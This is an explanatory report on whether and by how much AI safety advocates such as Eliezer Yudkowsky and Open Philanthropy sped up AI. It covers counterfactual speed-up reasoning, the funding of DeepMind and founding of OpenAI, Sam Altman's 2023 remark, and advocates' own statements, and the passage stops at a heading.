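# How much AI safety advocates sped up AI: the admissions and the estimates

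## What it means to say that someone sped up AI

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Since about 2000, a group of researchers, writers and funders, tiny at first and now large, has worked in public to reduce the risk that such systems cause a catastrophe. This report calls them all "safety advocates". Some of them also knew the founders of the leading AI companies, gave them ideas, money or introductions, and invented methods that the companies now use. This led to the suspicion that safety advocates sped up the arrival of the systems they feared. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in 2023 that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known safety advocate, had done so. Several advocates have said the same of themselves, and the few who have tried to estimate the speedup have given figures ranging from a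 few days to decades.

The size of the speedup matters because people still have to choose what safety work to do. A method that makes AI both safer and more useful may be well worth developing if it brings AGI forward by three days, but not if it does so by three years. Whether an earlier AGI is good or bad is a separate question. In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), the philosopher Toby Ord uses a simple model to show that the same one-year advance in all progress is a gain if the date of humanity's end is fixed and a loss if the end comes earlier too.

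### The people and the organisations

The oldest of the organisations was founded to speed up AI. Yudkowsky started it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and it is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI says its original goal was "accelerating progress" towards smarter-than-human AI. By its account, Yudkowsky realised sometime between 2000 and 2003 that getting such a system to share human values would be a separate problem, now known as alignment, and the institute moved most of its research there.

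According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the official mission of the institute (MIRI) until 2006 was to create a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". But John Burden (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, finds it unclear exactly when MIRI gave up trying to build advanced AI or make it arrive sooner. Today MIRI wants all AI development to stop until someone has solved alignment. Its early wish to speed up AI doesn't show that it changed the pace of anything in those years.

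In 2006 Yudkowsky began writing with the economist Robin Hanson and others on a group blog about bias and how to reason better. According to *A Brief History of LessWrong*, Yudkowsky left it in 2009 for a new community site, LessWrong, which first drew a large readership with a long series of his daily posts. The site declined in 2015 and 2016, and a team under Oliver Habryka took it over in 2017. Much of the argument about AI risk has taken place there. The institute also co-founded and ran a yearly conference, the Singularity Summit, where people interested in advanced AI could meet.

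Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in November 2010 to build general-purpose AI. Its early investors included Peter Thiel, Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also advised the company. Google bought it in January 2014.

OpenAI followed on 11 December 2015, as a non-profit research company with Altman and Musk as co-chairs. Its funders, again including Musk and Thiel, had committed $1 billion, of which OpenAI (2015) expected to spend only a tiny fraction in the next few years. In the founding announcement, OpenAI wrote that it was hard to imagine how much good human-level AI might do society, and just as hard to imagine how much damage it could do if people built or used it wrongly.

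In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017), a philanthropic funder with a programme on AI risk that has since been renamed Coefficient Giving, recommended a grant of $30 million to OpenAI over three years. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. The funder expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership, through influence on safety and governance, rather than from the money itself. It also knew that it was funding AI progress, since its grant page describes most of OpenAI's work at the time as advancing the state of the art. The page also discloses that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Christiano helped to invent reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly.

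The Amodei siblings went on to lead Anthropic, which dates its founding to the beginning of 2021. Its team included people who had worked on GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model. In May 2021 it raised $124 million in a round that Tallinn led and that Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main backer, joined. Anthropic (2021) called itself a safety and research company, and in the same announcement Dario Amodei said its goal was to make AI systems "more capable, general, and reliable". In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, and a dispute that had mostly involved a few hundred people reached a large audience.

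### A laboratory that opens ten years early

A speed-up is how much earlier a given level of AI arrives than it would have without some person, act or movement. Nobody can observe what would have happened without them (the counterfactual), so every figure for a speed-up rests on a guess about it.

Suppose a safety advocate introduces a scientist to a rich investor, and in 2010 the scientist opens a laboratory that aims to build AGI. Without the introduction, the scientist would have given up, and nobody would have opened a comparable laboratory until 2020. Suppose also that AGI arrives in 2040 with the introduction but would have arrived in 2042 without it. The advocate then sped up the opening of such a laboratory by ten years, but the arrival of AGI by only two.

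Catch-up accounts for the other eight years. It is the faster progress that a delayed world makes later because hardware, money and ideas have accumulated in the meantime. By 2020 chips are far cheaper than they were in 2010, other groups have published a decade of results, and investors who would have dismissed the idea now have money to invest. The late laboratory therefore makes in 22 years the progress that took the early one 30. The net speed-up is the lead that remains at the end point after catch-up, which here is two years.

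People who quote a speed-up often have the ten-year early start in mind, because emails, dates of incorporation and memories of a dinner give evidence of it. Getting from ten years to two requires a theory of what drives AI progress. If cheap hardware drives most of it, the late laboratory will catch up almost completely. If the slow step is training a generation of researchers, which can only begin once a laboratory exists, much more of the early start will remain.

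Even the ten years is partly a guess, because it depends on replaceability, or how soon someone else would have done the same thing. If another founder had been a year away from opening a similar laboratory, the introduction would have brought the start forward by one year, and AGI presumably by weeks or months.

A current forecast shows greater shrinkage than this example. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying the training of its latest model, as ABC News reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, ran the delay through its model of AI progress. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) reported the group's estimate that a six-week delay to this one training run, with other research continuing, would postpone dangerous capabilities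 by a median of two or three days, or about 6% of the delay. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly low.

Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days before it lets a new model help develop the next ones. If the company did this every time throughout a period of rapid AI-driven progress, the same forecasters would expect a median delay of about two weeks to the full automation of AI research and about four weeks to the automation of nearly all white-collar work. A short wait that recurs thus causes more delay than a long one that happens once, and the size of the effect depends on the end point chosen. These figures are a model's estimates of future delays. A claim about a past speed-up needs the same calculation for time saved instead of time lost, and most people who make such claims have not done one.

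The word "speed-up" has a stricter sense that can cause confusion. Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, distinguishes an "advancement", in which everything arrives earlier by a fixed amount, from a speed-up, in which the rate of progress increases. If v(t) is how well humanity is doing at time t, an advancement by δ replaces it with v(t + δ), so the world stays δ years ahead. A speed-up by a factor γ replaces it with v(γt). With γ = 1.01, the world does in 100 years what would have taken 101, and after 1,000 years it is ten years ahead. Neither idealised case covers catch-up, in which the lead shrinks. Nearly everyone who argues about who sped up AI means what Ord calls an advancement, measured at the moment AGI arrives.

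Ord gives a reason to think that many apparent speed-ups are only advancements. If an event was bound to happen, whoever causes it just changes its date. Farming seems to be an example, since people took it up independently in at least five parts of the world. The phonetic alphabet arose only once, so whoever invented it may have made a lasting difference to the pace of progress.

The appearance of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic within about eleven years is weak evidence that a fourth, unconnected group would have started a similar laboratory on its own. Musk and Thiel put money into both DeepMind and OpenAI, Tallinn put money into both DeepMind and Anthropic, and Anthropic's leaders came from OpenAI. Farming is a stronger example of a development that was coming regardless, because the groups that began it had never heard of one another.

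Ord also remarks that advancing all human progress by a year might take about a year's effort from everyone alive, so days are a more realistic unit than years. That should not count for much against claims about AI, because the field was small in 2010, and adding a year's worth of work to a small field takes far fewer people.

Since nobody knows the counterfactual, a careful estimator will spread the probability over several. Go back to the invented laboratory. Perhaps there is a 60% chance that someone else would have made the introduction within weeks, in which case the advocate sped up nothing. Perhaps there is a 30% chance that the net speed-up was two years, and a 10% chance that it was seven. The expected speed-up is the average of these, each weighted by its probability:

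0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.3 years

So the most likely answer is zero, but the average weighted by probability is about sixteen months. Two people who agree on every probability could report either one. More than half of the sixteen months comes from a case with a 10% chance of being true. Estimators sometimes give a 90% interval instead, a range they think has a 90% chance of containing the true value. Zero to two years would qualify here, although it leaves out the case that raises the average most.

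### Contributing, and making a difference

Open Philanthropy's grant certainly contributed to OpenAI, but it may not have made OpenAI any faster. The $30 million came to 3% of what OpenAI's founding donors had pledged, and to a larger share of what OpenAI meant to spend in those years. But OpenAI had significant funding from elsewhere, according to the grant page, and if another donor would have supplied the same $10 million a year, the money did not change OpenAI's pace. Open Philanthropy's seat on OpenAI's board might have changed it, in either direction. People who say they helped build the AI industry usually mean that they contributed to it. They sped it up only if their help was also hard to replace, which they can't easily judge from memory because they didn't see who else would have stepped in.

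The answer also depends heavily on what one imagines removing from history. Some claims are about one person. To assess Altman's claim about Yudkowsky, one would remove Yudkowsky, leave everybody else in place, and ask who would have written something similar or made the same introductions. Other claims are about a single technique, such as RLHF, and raise the narrower question of when another group would have found the method or a substitute that worked about as well.

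The date of a product release, at least, is certain. Without ChatGPT in November 2022, OpenAI or a competitor would probably have released something like it later, though how many months later is debatable. AGI would not necessarily arrive sooner by the same number of months, because an earlier release is an early start, like the laboratory's ten years.

Claims about the whole movement are the hardest to make precise, because they compare the actual world with one that had no AI safety advocates after 2000. In that world, any laboratory that owed its founding to them would not exist or would have started later, but whatever they did to slow AI down would not have happened either. Some of them would have had ordinary careers in AI research instead, where they might have sped AI up more than they did as advocates.

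Adding up the speed-ups of a movement's members also doesn't give the speed-up of the movement. Suppose two advocates had each been ready to introduce the scientist to the investor. If one had been absent, the other would have made the introduction and the laboratory would still have opened in 2010, so each advocate's speed-up is zero. If both had been absent, AGI would come two years later, so the pair's speed-up is two years. If instead the investor would only have listened to the two of them together, each has a speed-up of two years, and so does the pair. An estimate of a few days for RLHF and one of several years for the movement can therefore both be right.

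## Sam Altman's 2023 remark about Eliezer Yudkowsky

On 3 February 2023, about two months after the release of ChatGPT, Sam Altman wrote on Twitter that "eliezer has IMO done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had "certainly" got "many of us" interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funded when AGI was "extremely outside the overton window" (the range of ideas considered acceptable in public discussion), and had been "critical in the decision to start openai". In a follow-up, Altman added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this. Smoking Robot's *What The Hell Is This Photo Sam Altman Posted With Panicked AI* (2023) reproduced the original post later that month.

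The two men hardly knew each other. In December 2022, Yudkowsky told Altman on Twitter that, as far as he could remember, they had never met. Later in February 2023, TIME reported, Altman posted a selfie with Yudkowsky and the musician Grimes. So if Yudkowsky influenced a decision Altman made in 2015, he did it through his writing or through other people.

Altman made four claims that need different kinds of checking. Other people saw Yudkowsky help DeepMind and attract a following, so their accounts can confirm or refute Altman's. Yudkowsky's part in the start of OpenAI depends on what persuaded Altman and his co-founders, which Altman knows better than anyone. Ranking Yudkowsky above everyone else requires knowing how much everyone else sped up AI.

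### Why a peace prize

Altman brought up the prize because of his view about timing. He added in the same post that he still thought the best combination was probably short timelines, in which AGI arrives soon, and a slow takeoff, in which the step from the first AGI to much more powerful systems is gradual.

He made the case at more length that month in an essay for OpenAI, reposted on LessWrong as *Sam Altman Planning for AGI and beyond*. He argued that if AGI comes early, people will probably find it easier to coordinate, and there will be less of a "compute overhang", a stock of computing power that a newly invented AGI could expand into at once. Less overhang would make a slow takeoff more likely, giving people time to adapt and to solve the safety problem by experiment.

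On this view, someone who hastened AGI by frightening people about it helped the world, and a peace prize would be a fair if cheeky reward. Yudkowsky believes that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. To him, the remark amounts to an accusation that he helped cause the disaster he has spent his adult life trying to prevent.

Altman's argument about overhang is also in tension with his claim about acceleration. Computing power that accumulates during a delay is one of the main causes of catch-up. If a large overhang would have built up without Yudkowsky, AI would have recovered much of the lost time once somebody started in earnest. A larger overhang would therefore make an early start more beneficial in Altman's view, but it would also mean that the early start saved less time.

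### The people who became interested

Yudkowsky almost certainly got many people interested in AGI. The New York Times published a profile of him in September 2025, which the Indian newspaper DT Next reprinted as *DoomsdAI*. The Times reporter writes that he routinely meets employees of top AI companies who tell him, a little sheepishly, that *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* inspired their choice of career. Yudkowsky began publishing this work of fan fiction in 2010 to introduce people to his ideas about reasoning. Some of his young readers went to work for his institute, and others took jobs at companies such as OpenAI and Google.

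Other people had also predicted superhuman AI, but with less effect on the field. In *Conversation among Cade Metz, Michael Vassar, Jessica Taylor*, an exchange with a New York Times reporter writing a book about AI, one participant asks why Yudkowsky had this influence and the inventor Ray Kurzweil did not. Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* fits the common comparison between belief in the singularity and religion much better, yet his work never caught on in the same way. Yudkowsky succeeded in creating a community of people who saw AGI as dangerous, which he had set out to do in the early 2000s.

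Many of these readers were probably easy to replace, though. Someone who read the Harry Potter story at school and joined OpenAI in 2020 probably took a job that other able programmers wanted, and OpenAI might otherwise have hired someone nearly as good. In that case, Yudkowsky mainly changed who did the work. Some of his readers also went into safety research, and it is unclear how much that sped up AI, if at all.

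Before about 2012, few trained researchers regarded AGI as a respectable aim, so one more convert could make a real difference. Shane Legg, the DeepMind co-founder who knew Yudkowsky, is the obvious candidate. Yudkowsky may have shaped how Legg thought about the dangers, but he is less likely to have given Legg the ambition to build AGI. Legg had written a doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence by 2008, and he has credited Kurzweil's book with first leading him to expect AGI within a few decades.

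### DeepMind's first money

Yudkowsky's help to DeepMind in 2010 is easier to establish. Millicosm's *Book Review* retells the story from *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's book about Demis Hassabis and the company. Hassabis and Legg went to America to find seed capital. Legg took them to the Singularity Summit, run by Yudkowsky's institute, and introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky then introduced the pair to Peter Thiel, who invested. The New York Times also dates the introduction to 2010 and calls Thiel the company's first major investor. StationLM's *The Last Invention*, a podcast summary, puts his stake at $2.5 million. It is a weak source for an exact figure but good enough for the scale.

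Altman was therefore right that Yudkowsky helped DeepMind get funded and that money for AGI was scarce. Hassabis recalled in 2026 that he pitched a few venture capitalists in 2010 on a plan to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else, and that "people were quite confused" (McDowell, 2026).

But Thiel needed little persuading that the subject mattered. He was an early funder of Yudkowsky's institute (New Statesman, 2025). At the 2009 summit he sat on a panel with Yudkowsky, moderated by Michael Vassar, also of the institute. According to The New Atlantis, Thiel told the audience that once he had found out about the singularity, it was natural to get on board. Any founder seeking money for AGI would have had Thiel near the top of a short list. Vassar knew him well enough to make an introduction, and Legg could also have approached him directly.

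The introduction is the part everyone quotes, but it was easy to replace. If the summit had taken place with the same people but without the introduction, Thiel and the founders would probably still have met, perhaps that same weekend or perhaps some months later.

If Yudkowsky had been absent from 2000 onwards, however, there would have been no Singularity Institute, and probably no summit where DeepMind's founders could meet Thiel, a billionaire who already took AGI seriously. Thiel might have developed the interest anyway, since Kurzweil was also writing about the singularity, or he might have been as confused about AGI as other investors. Yudkowsky's largest contribution to DeepMind may therefore have been the ten years he spent making AGI a topic that could interest a wealthy investor.

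DeepMind had more trouble finding other investors at first. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn stayed out of the first round, invested in the second and third, and ended up with about 1% of the company. His investment was valuable, but he would not have got DeepMind started because he joined only after others had led.

The shortage did not last. In 2012 a neural network from Geoffrey Hinton's group at the University of Toronto won ImageNet, an image-recognition contest, by a wide margin, and large technology companies began to compete for people who could build such systems. By early 2014 DeepMind had a choice of buyers. According to *Book review*, another review of Mallaby's book, Facebook offered more than Google, but Hassabis turned it down because Mark Zuckerberg did not seem to see that AI was more important than virtual reality or 3D printing. Musk also tried to buy the company. Hassabis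 chose Google mainly because it credibly promised enough computing power.

A laboratory that nobody would fund in 2010 could therefore probably have raised money by 2013 or 2014, which limits how many years Yudkowsky's help can have brought the founding forward. Hassabis and Legg would also have kept working in the meantime, perhaps at a university, at a company started with less money, or at Google once it began hiring. Any of these would have shortened the delay.

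### The decision to start OpenAI

Yudkowsky's part in OpenAI is harder to check because nobody describes anything specific he did, such as making an introduction or attending a dinner. We can only compare Altman's statement that he was critical in the decision to start OpenAI with a set of documents from 2015.

In February 2015 Altman published a blog post, quoted in Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*, that presented superhuman machine intelligence as a threat to the existence of humanity. His worry was close to Yudkowsky's. According to the NonZero Newsletter, Altman feared a superintelligence that could survive and improve itself without people, and might therefore discard them. He recommended *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose thinking overlapped heavily with Yudkowsky's. Altman also thanked Luke Muehlhauser, then the executive director of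 Yudkowsky's institute, among others, for reading drafts of the post. The institute's ideas had plainly reached Altman by then, though he and Yudkowsky had not met.

Altman could have found these ideas elsewhere. The NonZero Newsletter points out that Silicon Valley has a disproportionate number of science fiction fans, who like to imagine where technology is going. In the same post, Altman wrote that one of the main benefits of superintelligence was that it might help people upload themselves and live forever in computers, an idea people had been writing about for decades.

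On 25 May 2015, Altman sent Musk an email that later became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He wrote that he had been wondering whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI, and had concluded that it almost certainly could not. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He asked whether Y Combinator, the start-up investor he then ran, should start a Manhattan Project for AI. Musk thought it was probably worth a conversation. In June Altman sent him a plan for a small laboratory that would build the first general AI, with safety as a leading requirement.

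Two beliefs produced this plan: that AGI was possible and could be catastrophic, and that the right response was to build it before Google did. Yudkowsky probably influenced the first, directly or through Bostrom and others. He did not hold the second, and he saw the launch of OpenAI as a calamity. His warnings may have been critical to the decision to start OpenAI, even though he disagreed with that response to them.

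Musk was the other decisive founder. *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) describes him as the young non-profit's primary funder, and Musk puts his donations at $38 million, according to California Insider's *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*. If Yudkowsky brought Musk to the cause, that alone might justify the word "critical". A Bloomberg newsletter from spring 2023, preserved in Digitalwala India's *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023), credits Yudkowsky with helping to convince Musk to take the risk seriously.

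Musk also had a more personal motive. The LessWrong *Book review* also reports that he had invested in DeepMind and boasted of it to Google co-founder Larry Page, which may have helped prompt Google to buy the company. It says that when DeepMind rejected Musk's own bid in favour of Google's, he turned against Hassabis. Losing the leading AI laboratory to a rival gave Musk a reason to want another one, whatever he had read about superintelligence.

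Musk's lawsuit went to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026, and he and Altman both testified under oath. Musk accused Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, of taking his donations for a charity and turning it into a business. The two sides disagreed about almost everything, but both described DeepMind as the rival. Musk said OpenAI was founded as an open-source charity to counter the existential risks of AI built for profit. Altman testified that Musk left in 2018 because he had lost faith in the company, and the court saw an email in which Musk doubted that OpenAI would ever be a "serious counterweight" to DeepMind, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. OpenAI has also said that Musk left to build a relevant competitor to DeepMind himself, according to Euronews (2026).

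Musk and Altman are suing each other, yet both describe OpenAI as an answer to Google and DeepMind, so that part is probably true. The trial reveals little about Yudkowsky's influence, because it was about money, control and what the founders had promised, and nobody needed to settle who had first persuaded either man to worry about AI. PBS's *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings in trial pitting him* describes how OpenAI's lawyer questioned Musk about emails, written before the founding, on what legal form the company should take.

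Yudkowsky also has a second, indirect connection to OpenAI through its rivalry with DeepMind. If he was necessary for DeepMind, and Musk and Altman founded OpenAI because Google had bought DeepMind, then he was also necessary for OpenAI, even if Altman never read his work. Thiel might also have passed on news about DeepMind, since he had a stake in it, was close to Altman and became one of OpenAI's funders. But Google did not depend on DeepMind for its lead in AI, since it had its own deep learning group from 2011 and hired Hinton in 2013. Altman and Musk could well have feared Google in 2015 even if DeepMind had never existed.

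Someone else might have founded a laboratory like OpenAI. A person who was in the AI risk scene in 2015 recalled on Astral Codex Ten that people there were considering this among other options, although the most careful thinkers opposed it. In a remark quoted on QuoteWise, Yudkowsky traced OpenAI to a conference on what to do about the risk of AI disaster. He probably meant the January 2015 meeting in Puerto Rico, which Musk attended.

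If the idea was circulating, then Altman, Musk or any other single founder was easier to replace than he looks. That would also strengthen the case that Yudkowsky mattered, because the people discussing the idea had gathered largely around his concerns. But it would spread the responsibility too. By 2015 Bostrom, Tallinn and many others were drawing attention to AI risk without Yudkowsky's prompting, so one can't simply credit him with everything they did afterwards.

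### More than anyone else

The best argument for Altman's ranking is that Yudkowsky's influence came before two of the leading laboratories, DeepMind and OpenAI. Hassabis was essential to DeepMind and Altman to OpenAI, but if Yudkowsky was essential to both, his absence would have set AI back more than the absence of either Hassabis or Altman. Anthropic would not have existed either, because its leaders came from OpenAI.

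This works only if he was hard to replace in both cases. The introduction to Thiel was easy to replace, and by 2015 Altman and Musk had several other sources for their fears. Each step that somebody else could have taken reduces the expected speed-up. Suppose there was an even chance that DeepMind would have found comparable money within a year anyway, and an even chance that Altman and Musk would have started a laboratory around 2015 without Yudkowsky's influence. If the two were independent, the chance that he was needed for both is one in four.

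The ranking also leaves out the people who made the technology work. In 2012, Hinton and his students showed that large neural networks trained on graphics chips could beat every other method at recognising images. One of those students, Ilya Sutskever, later co-founded OpenAI. Yudkowsky had no part in that result, and without it, or a similar one from another group, neither DeepMind nor OpenAI would have had much to scale up. In 2017, researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Someone else would presumably have found these methods eventually, just as someone else would have made an introduction at a conference, which takes less talent.

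Altman put "IMO" in front of the claim and did not compare Yudkowsky with any of these people, so his ranking is unsupported. Yudkowsky, Thiel, Hassabis and Musk are also hard to rank because they were all part of the same chain of events, and each could be credited with the same months of acceleration.

### Altman as a witness

Altman knew about OpenAI's founding first-hand but about DeepMind's funding only by hearsay. In 2010 he was running Loopt, a start-up that let people share their location with friends, and he had nothing to do with DeepMind. He presumably heard about its funding later, perhaps from Thiel. He is one of the two or three best living witnesses to the founding of OpenAI, but he was reducing a decision by several people to half a sentence on Twitter more than seven years later.

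Altman also had motives for the remark, since in early 2023 he ran the company that Yudkowsky's warnings most directly concerned. Saying that AGI's chief critic did the most to speed it up makes the critic look complicit or foolish, and gives the company respectable origins in the study of AI risk. The Bloomberg newsletter that Digitalwala India reposted compared the remark to rubbing salt in a wound and suggested that Altman might have been trolling. Yudkowsky replied that he could not know whether Altman was trolling him, and Altman declined to comment.

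Altman's remark could be both teasing and true. If he had only wanted to hurt Yudkowsky, he could have stopped at the first sentence. Instead he gave examples specific enough that other people could have contradicted them. He also gave Yudkowsky some of the credit for the founding of his own company, which founders rarely do as a joke.

Altman's reputation for honesty came up at length in the 2026 trial. A former board member and several former OpenAI officials had testified about a "toxic culture of lying", and Musk's lawyer put the accusation to Altman, who denied it and said he believed he was honest and trustworthy. Musk has called him a liar and a swindler, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). Musk was suing him, so that should not count for much, but the former colleagues' testimony is a reason to rely on Altman only where somebody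 else backs him up. Mallaby's account of the introduction to Thiel supports what he said about DeepMind. The only support for the word "critical" is Altman's 2015 blog post, which shows that he shared Yudkowsky's fear and had help from Yudkowsky's colleague in writing about it.

### How the remark travelled

People who repeated the remark usually included the praise but left out the claim that Yudkowsky had sped up AI. The New York Times profile mentions that Altman gave Yudkowsky a critical part in OpenAI's founding and floated the idea of a peace prize for him. A reader who knew only this version would think Altman was praising him for warning the world about AI. The reporter himself then added that Google too owes some of its success in AI to Yudkowsky, because of the introduction to Thiel. This claim is defensible if "some" means a small part.

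Farrell (2025), in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, introduced Yudkowsky as an AI guru who Altman thinks deserves a Nobel Prize, leaving out "might", "one day" and what the prize would be for. Alton, in the Spectator piece *The end is nigh*, cited the line about OpenAI, along with the introduction to DeepMind's first funder, as evidence of the reach of Yudkowsky's influence. The New Statesman's reviewer cited the prize remark against Yudkowsky, listing it with Thiel's donations and a joke from Yudkowsky's forum that Musk and Grimes had bonded over, to show that "the worst people in the world already admire this guy".

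Writers came to treat Altman's remark, which may have been a joke at Yudkowsky's expense, as a testimonial, and then as a testimonial from the wrong sort of person. None of them asked how much sooner AGI would come because of Yudkowsky. The Times profile did claim that nothing the young rationalists did at companies like OpenAI and Google slowed the pace of AI progress. That may be true, but testing it would require knowing how fast those companies would have moved without the rationalists, and the profile offers no more evidence on that than Altman did.

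### What is missing for a number

Yudkowsky helped DeepMind get its first major investor and drew many people towards AGI. He probably also helped persuade OpenAI's founders that AGI was possible and dangerous, but Altman's claim that he was "critical" rests mostly on Altman's own memory. Altman's claim that Yudkowsky did more than anyone else is unsupported.

To estimate how many months DeepMind's early funding sped up AI, one needs to know when Hassabis and Legg would have found comparable money without Yudkowsky, and how much of the delay would later have been made up. The size of Thiel's cheque doesn't help with either question. The same cheque would have mattered little if another investor was a month away, but a great deal if none would have come before 2013.

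Counting the people who became interested has the same problem, since the number of Yudkowsky's readers at AI companies doesn't show who would otherwise have had their jobs. Any figure for OpenAI would also partly repeat the figure for DeepMind, since Altman and Musk were reacting to Google's purchase of DeepMind.

Altman could estimate one of the missing dates himself. He knows roughly when he began to think about AGI and what he was reading at the time, so he could at least guess when, if ever, he would have started a laboratory without Yudkowsky's influence. He gave no such date in the post, and even the strongest reading of "critical" does not establish whether OpenAI would have opened six months later, five years later or never.

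## What safety advocates have said about their own part

Altman was talking about somebody else, but safety advocates have also talked about themselves. Few of their statements are confessions to having sped up AI, though people sometimes cite them that way. An advocate can admit to an act, such as investing in a laboratory, without claiming that it changed anything. Some do admit that AI is arriving sooner because of what they or their allies did. Others regret how things have turned out, and many accuse somebody else.

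Safety advocates' admissions bear directly on the size of a speed-up only when they say that their actions sped up AI. Admitting to an action shows at most that they took it early, not how soon someone else would have done the same thing. People can also regret failing to stop AI without having sped it up at all.

### Yudkowsky on the launch of OpenAI

In a 2021 Twitter thread about how much social status billionaires deserve, Yudkowsky wrote that the launch of OpenAI had "trashed humanity's chances of survival". He said that nobody involved in it could reasonably claim to have done anything else in their lives that mattered by comparison, and that their net impact was their share of the harm, "plus a rounding error".

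Musk was the billionaire in question, but the verdict applies to everyone who took part in the launch. Yudkowsky did not take part. The verdict is about harm, and only indirectly about speed. Readers of the thread understood Yudkowsky to be mourning a "nascent spirit of cooperation" that the launch had destroyed. Distrust between laboratories may well hasten AGI, because each hurries to stay ahead of the others. But it could also make AGI more dangerous without changing when it arrives, if laboratories become less willing to share safety work or to stop together. One LessWrong reader doubted that there had been much cooperation to lose, since countries only partly cooperate on nuclear weapons and carbon emissions, and AI then cost far less to build.

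Later that year a member of the Effective Altruism Forum extended the verdict to effective altruism itself, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good and has supplied AI safety with much of its money and many of its recruits. The member argued that if the harm of OpenAI's launch far outweighs everything else its founders ever did, then by playing even a small part in popularising AI safety, the movement has done more harm than good. That follows only if popularising AI safety helped to cause the launch, which Yudkowsky had not claimed, though Altman would two years later.

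Yudkowsky talked about OpenAI's launch again in 2025, on a podcast with the journalist Ezra Klein. Big Think quotes him as saying, "That was the day I realized that humanity probably wasn't going to survive this." A commenter on the LessWrong post *What just happened* remembers him saying something similar in another interview, "I did my crying in 2015". Both are recollections from years later, but his 2021 verdict came before ChatGPT, so he had formed his opinion of OpenAI before the company succeeded.

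He also "admitted defeat", as TIME put it, on 1 April 2022, when he announced that his institute's new mission was "Death With Dignity" and put humanity's chance of survival at zero. He was conceding that he had not prevented the disaster he expected, which is different from admitting that he had helped cause it.

Julia Longoria, a journalist at Vox, interviewed him at a gathering of LessWrong readers for a series that later reached listeners of The TED AI Show through *The magic intelligence in the sky* (2025). She asked whether he felt gratified that his ideas had entered the mainstream. He replied that they had done so in catastrophic circumstances, that he had been trying to stop things going terribly, and that "I did not get the thing I wanted." Longoria concludes that, in his mind, his message has backfired, though that word is hers. In the broadcast conversation, the only thing he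 called his fault was the gathering itself.

### An admission without a source

A LessWrong user wrote that "by his own admission" Yudkowsky mainly got a ton of people interested in AI, helped OpenAI and DeepMind come into existence, and made the situation dramatically worse by his own standards. This would be an admission of a huge effect, but the user cited no source. Someone who replied vaguely remembered Yudkowsky saying things like that, but could only recall a different tweet, to the effect that everyone was getting along until Elon Musk blew it all up. That tweet, if it exists, blames Musk rather than Yudkowsky himself.

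Nobody seems to have produced Yudkowsky's original admission. The supposed admission and Altman's tweet of February 2023 both mention interest in AGI, help for DeepMind and help for OpenAI. The user may have remembered Altman's words as Yudkowsky's and combined them with Yudkowsky's verdict on OpenAI. Yudkowsky thinks OpenAI's launch was a catastrophe, and Altman says Yudkowsky was critical to it. Together, these statements imply that Yudkowsky did enormous harm, but he made only the first.

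He may have said it somewhere, perhaps in a deleted tweet or late in a long interview, but the attribution is hearsay until someone finds the original.

The person who replied also thought such an admission would be mistaken. Ten years earlier, this user had expected AGI to come from finance, or from companies such as Google, Microsoft or Facebook with no particular concern for safety. They saw the lead of OpenAI and DeepMind as a clear improvement and credited Yudkowsky with it. On that view, Yudkowsky changed who would build AGI, which could be true whether he brought the date forward by ten years or not at all.

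Journalists have been more willing than Yudkowsky to say that he had a large effect on AI. Hagey (2025) makes this claim in the title *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*. Much of the account describes what Yudkowsky did, including introducing DeepMind's founders to Thiel. Hagey also describes conversations between Thiel and Altman about DeepMind's progress, which make it more likely that Yudkowsky's help to DeepMind had some influence on OpenAI. But the account doesn't show when either lab would have started without him.

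### A funder repeats a criticism

In 2021 Alexander Berger, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, raised the possibility that safety advocates had sped up AI. He told 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist organisation that gives career advice, that the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen thought one of the biggest results of effective altruists' concern about AI risk had been the creation of DeepMind and OpenAI and faster AI progress overall. Nielsen has also questioned whether alignment research itself speeds up AI.

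Berger gave Nielsen's claim as an example of how well-meaning people could do harm by drawing attention to a risk, and he complained that the movement had not grappled with it much. He was careful not to say that Nielsen was "necessarily right" or that the result would clearly be bad.

Berger was passing on a criticism of the movement's warnings, not judging Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI. His remark is good evidence that a leading funder took the criticism seriously before ChatGPT existed, but it adds no evidence that the criticism is correct.

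### Oliver Habryka's messages

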